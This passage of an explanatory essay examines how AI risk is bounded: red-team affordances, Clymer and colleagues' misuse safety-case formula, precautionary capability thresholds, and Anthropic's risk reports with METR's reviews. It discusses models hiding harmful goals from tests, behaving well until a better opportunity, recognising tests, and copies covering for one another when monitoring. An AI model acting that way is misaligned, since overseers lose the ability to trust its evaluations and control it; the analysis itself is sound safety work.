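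The researchers also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. In biology, the retrained version was generally the most capable, but the researchers hadn't retrained the others. Both results are lower bounds on capability that better retraining could raise, so the difference between them could overstate or understate the added risk. The researchers expect that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, which would make the comparison cautious. They also warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models up to High even if each release adds little.

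### What an affordance is worth

In the batch example, an evaluator can calculate how much extra affordance makes up for a red team's lack of skill. Suppose the inspector opens one item in ten and recognises all of the red team's harmful items, but only half of the model's. She then detects each of the model's harmful items with probability 0.05, and the true worst case is 7.17 units of harm. If the evaluator has the inspector open only one item in 20 when the red team attacks, the detection probability for the red team's items is also 0.05, and the red team's best attack also does 7.17 units of harm.

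But if the inspector would recognise only one in five of the model's harmful items, the true worst case is 18.2 units, while the red team still reports 7.17. The evaluator can't choose the right affordance without knowing how well the model can disguise harm. If she knew that, she could calculate the worst case without a red team.

An affordance may not help with the skill a model lacks. Most of the improvement that Wallace and colleagues got in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the retrained one found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time. The retrained model failed for reasons that extra affordances don't fix, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

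Of the affordances an evaluator can grant, retries come closest to having a measured value. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That estimate covers one affordance, one model and one test. On biology questions, asking the model many times and taking the most common answer brought no improvement. Nobody has a general way to convert an affordance into a gain in performance, and it's hard to see how there could be one when the value of an affordance depends so much on what was holding the attacker back.

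### Days of work and chances of success

A developer can also put a red team's result into a model of how attackers behave. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise some risk above a threshold T. She first turns words such as "low risk" into numbers so that she can compare an estimate with T. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might use the assistant to cause large-scale harm.

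The red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after t days of work with an assistant that has no safeguards. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the extra time it takes to get r requests answered when the safeguards are on. Then the chance of success with safeguards, p_post, satisfies

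p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The safeguards delay the novice's progress but don't otherwise change it. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Only novices who finish can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. If half of all novices would keep going for 20 days, 5% of attempts succeed. Suppose that with safeguards, the red team needs 60 extra days to get its answers, and only one novice in 20 would last 80 days. Then 0.5% of attempts succeed. If 0.2% would succeed without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.3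 percentage points.

A better red team might have needed only five extra days. If 45% of novices would keep trying for 25 days, 4.5% of attempts would succeed, nine times the earlier figure. The risk calculated from a red team's time is therefore a lower bound on the risk from the best possible attacker.

In the safety case, the developer argues that the red team's result is an upper bound because the red team is better than the attackers. The developer hires people with proven skill, gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have, and pays a bonus for results that raise the risk estimate. Anyone who owns shares in the company is excluded, since they would profit from finding nothing. The argument is believable when the attackers are novices, but it wouldn't be if the attacker were a model more capable than the red team.

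The same safety case ranks the affordances a red-teamer can be given. From least to most generous, she may have to find an answer without knowing what it should be and lose points for mistakes, may submit as many guesses as she likes, or may know the correct answer from the start. Clymer and colleagues choose the middle option. The developer can't tell from the ranking how many days of a novice's work each step is equivalent to.

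### Six assumptions about novices

The formula rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The right-hand column shows one way each assumption could make the estimate too low.

| Assumption | How the risk could be higher |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of work | Someone succeeds sooner |
| A fixed number of attempts happens each year, evenly spread | A successful attempt inspires others |
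| Attempts are independent | Novices share what they learn |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It makes possible what no amount of time would have |
| Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or the order | Novices drop the requests that are hardest to get answered |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Extra requests turn out to help |

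The last two assumptions fix the attacker's behaviour instead of giving the attacker more options. The same mistake produced the figure of 0.003 units in the batch example. A developer can avoid this mistake by assuming a behaviour that is at least as bad as any alternative. For instance, Clymer and colleagues want the daily number of requests to be an upper limit for the whole attempt.

### Three months to respond

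The red team's figure may not stay correct after release, when far more people look for weaknesses, so the safety case assumes that the safeguards fail.

In a simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards stop working entirely at a chosen moment. Each novice's chance of success then rises at the unprotected rate, starting from the point that person had reached. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the yearly risk passes T three months after the failure. The developer has committed to noticing and correcting such a problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access, which leaves a margin of two months.

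The simulation assumes an attack that defeats the safeguards, so this part of the argument doesn't need a red team to find one. The developer still has to test whether she can respond within a month, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that she practise before release.

The three-month figure also depends on news of the failure not changing how many people make attempts or when. If the risk rises roughly in a straight line from zero after the safeguards fail, and three times as many people then make attempts, it reaches T in one month instead of three, which leaves no margin beyond the one-month response. The argument also doesn't work for harm that takes only a few days, because the response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

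The result is an upper bound if every assumption holds, but many steps rely on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also worry that very conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason, which is another example of the price of robustness.

### Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise

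Companies often require stronger safeguards for models above some capability threshold. To show that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator has to rely on the model's failures on tests, which are weak evidence. The alternative is to assume that the model is above the threshold.

Kaur's way of weighing the stakes also shows when this makes sense. If leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one, the safeguards are worthwhile unless the evaluator is about 99% sure that the model is below the threshold. Few tests could provide that much certainty about a capable new model.

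OpenAI was already doing this in 2025. Wallace and colleagues mention that the company treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology and chemistry. That December, according to Coulton's short Bloomberg report *OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI began planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests, strengthening them for defensive security work, and setting up an advisory council that would include experienced cyber defenders.

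In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next level, Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. The released version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

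Treating a model as High puts an upper bound on its capability level only if the model isn't Critical, so the developer still has to show that it hasn't reached the Critical threshold. The same difficulty arises there, as it did for OpenAI in August. The assumption also doesn't limit the damage by itself, so the developer needs evidence that its safeguards are strong enough for any model at the assumed level.

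Withholding capabilities hurts legitimate users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own company's software. The pessimistic assumption causes this harm only when the model is really below the threshold. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was above it, so the restrictions at launch no longer depended on that assumption. Access rules and launch dates therefore don't measure the harm the assumption causes. To measure it, a developer would have to count the legitimate requests its safeguards refuse and estimate how often it had classed a model too high.

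Anthropic made a much less demanding precautionary decision. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model was below a threshold for automating AI research, but said that a clear ruling was difficult. On a test of making a piece of software run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new set of supporting tools, more than twice what it achieved with the standard set-up. Anthropic's threshold for that test was 300-fold.

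Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report*, this was to avoid relying on difficult, subjective judgements of capability. Here the assumption mostly takes staff time, because crossing the threshold obliges the company to write a report rather than withhold the model.

### Where Anthropic's reports are pessimistic

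The reports contain few worst-case assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four catastrophic risks. It rates both the risk of sabotage by the company's own models and the risk of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

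These are the main premises behind the ratings for sabotage and automated research, with the basis for each.

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Every model more capable than Opus 4.5 needs a sabotage report | Precaution |
| All developers have models and practices like Anthropic's (used for an industry-wide rating) | Assumption |
| Opus 4.6 has no lasting harmful goals | Tests, and experience with earlier models |
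| It couldn't hide such goals from the tests | Exercises with models trained or instructed to misbehave |
| Copies don't cover for one another when they grade or monitor | Transcripts read by hand, and small tests |
| It can't replace an entry-level researcher | A survey of 16 staff |

Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models works for Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.5 had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable and had shown no significant warning signs in wide use. Anthropic says it can't use this argument to declare all its future models safe. It also considers the possibility that a model behaves well for many months only to avoid being caught, which would make its good behaviour poor evidence of safety. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for current models, since it would expect some less careful failures to have come first.

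The exercises with misbehaving models are positive controls of the kind that Kaur says laboratories rarely report. In one, an automated audit identified concerning behaviour in seven of ten models instructed to act oddly. In others, the auditors found problems in all four models with subtly harmful training and in all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic. If an audit catches 70% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the odds of misalignment by 70%. Anthropic believes its methods have improved since, but the models in these exercises were older and weaker than Opus 4.6.

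Anthropic used Claude models to grade and monitor Opus 4.6 during training and testing, and it judged collusion between the models unlikely, which is nearly the opposite of assuming that all copies share one aim. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and saw no signs that a grader had deliberately changed a score. In several small tests, Opus 4.6 had a chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and it did nothing concerning.

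This evidence would be enough to reject the idea that copies always cooperate. It's harder to show that they cooperate rarely enough for a developer to rely on it. The developer in the batch example needed a rate of at most 1% before she could drop random inspection. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 tests without any cooperation, and the tests count only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

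Anthropic doesn't think any one of its arguments about goals is enough, so it relies on them together. Combining them adds less assurance if a model that is good at deception could defeat all of them at once.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument in eight claims, part of which resembles a worst-case assumption. The third claim is that severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and present across many situations is very unlikely. The sixth is that if such misalignment existed anyway, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

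Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The risk by this route is then 0.01 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.4%. An evaluator who assumed the misalignment would report 40%. Almost all of the reassurance therefore comes from the third claim, which rests on tests, training practices and experience with earlier models. This makes the final rating a best estimate, and the true risk could be higher or lower.

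### What METR accepted and what it rejected

METR reviewed both of the February arguments. In March 2026 it agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the tests for harmful goals, because Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

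In May, METR was harsher about automated research, finding Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that models could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

The survey's unanimous answer establishes little. None of the 16 participants thought that, within three months, better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence). With 15 answers instead of 16, the figure would be 18%, so the miscount matters little by itself. The larger problem is that the opinion could be wrong even if all staff shared it.

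METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because METR's own evaluations since the release had suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence can support a best estimate in this way, but an upper bound that rests on a false premise is unsupported even if the risk turns out to be small.

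In both reviews, METR based some of its confidence on the absence of trouble after release. This is reasonable evidence that a model does not misbehave whenever it can, but much weaker evidence that it is not waiting for a better opportunity. The best-attack-rate assumption is meant to cover an attacker that waits.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", as The Next Web reported. The August report covered the period up to 15 July and included newer models, among them Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The February rating may therefore have been right for the models it described, but it couldn't serve as a limit for later ones, and it was out of date within six months.

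METR also reviewed parts of this report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

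For automated research, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer who had treated the models as above the threshold from the start could have chosen safeguards without settling that question.
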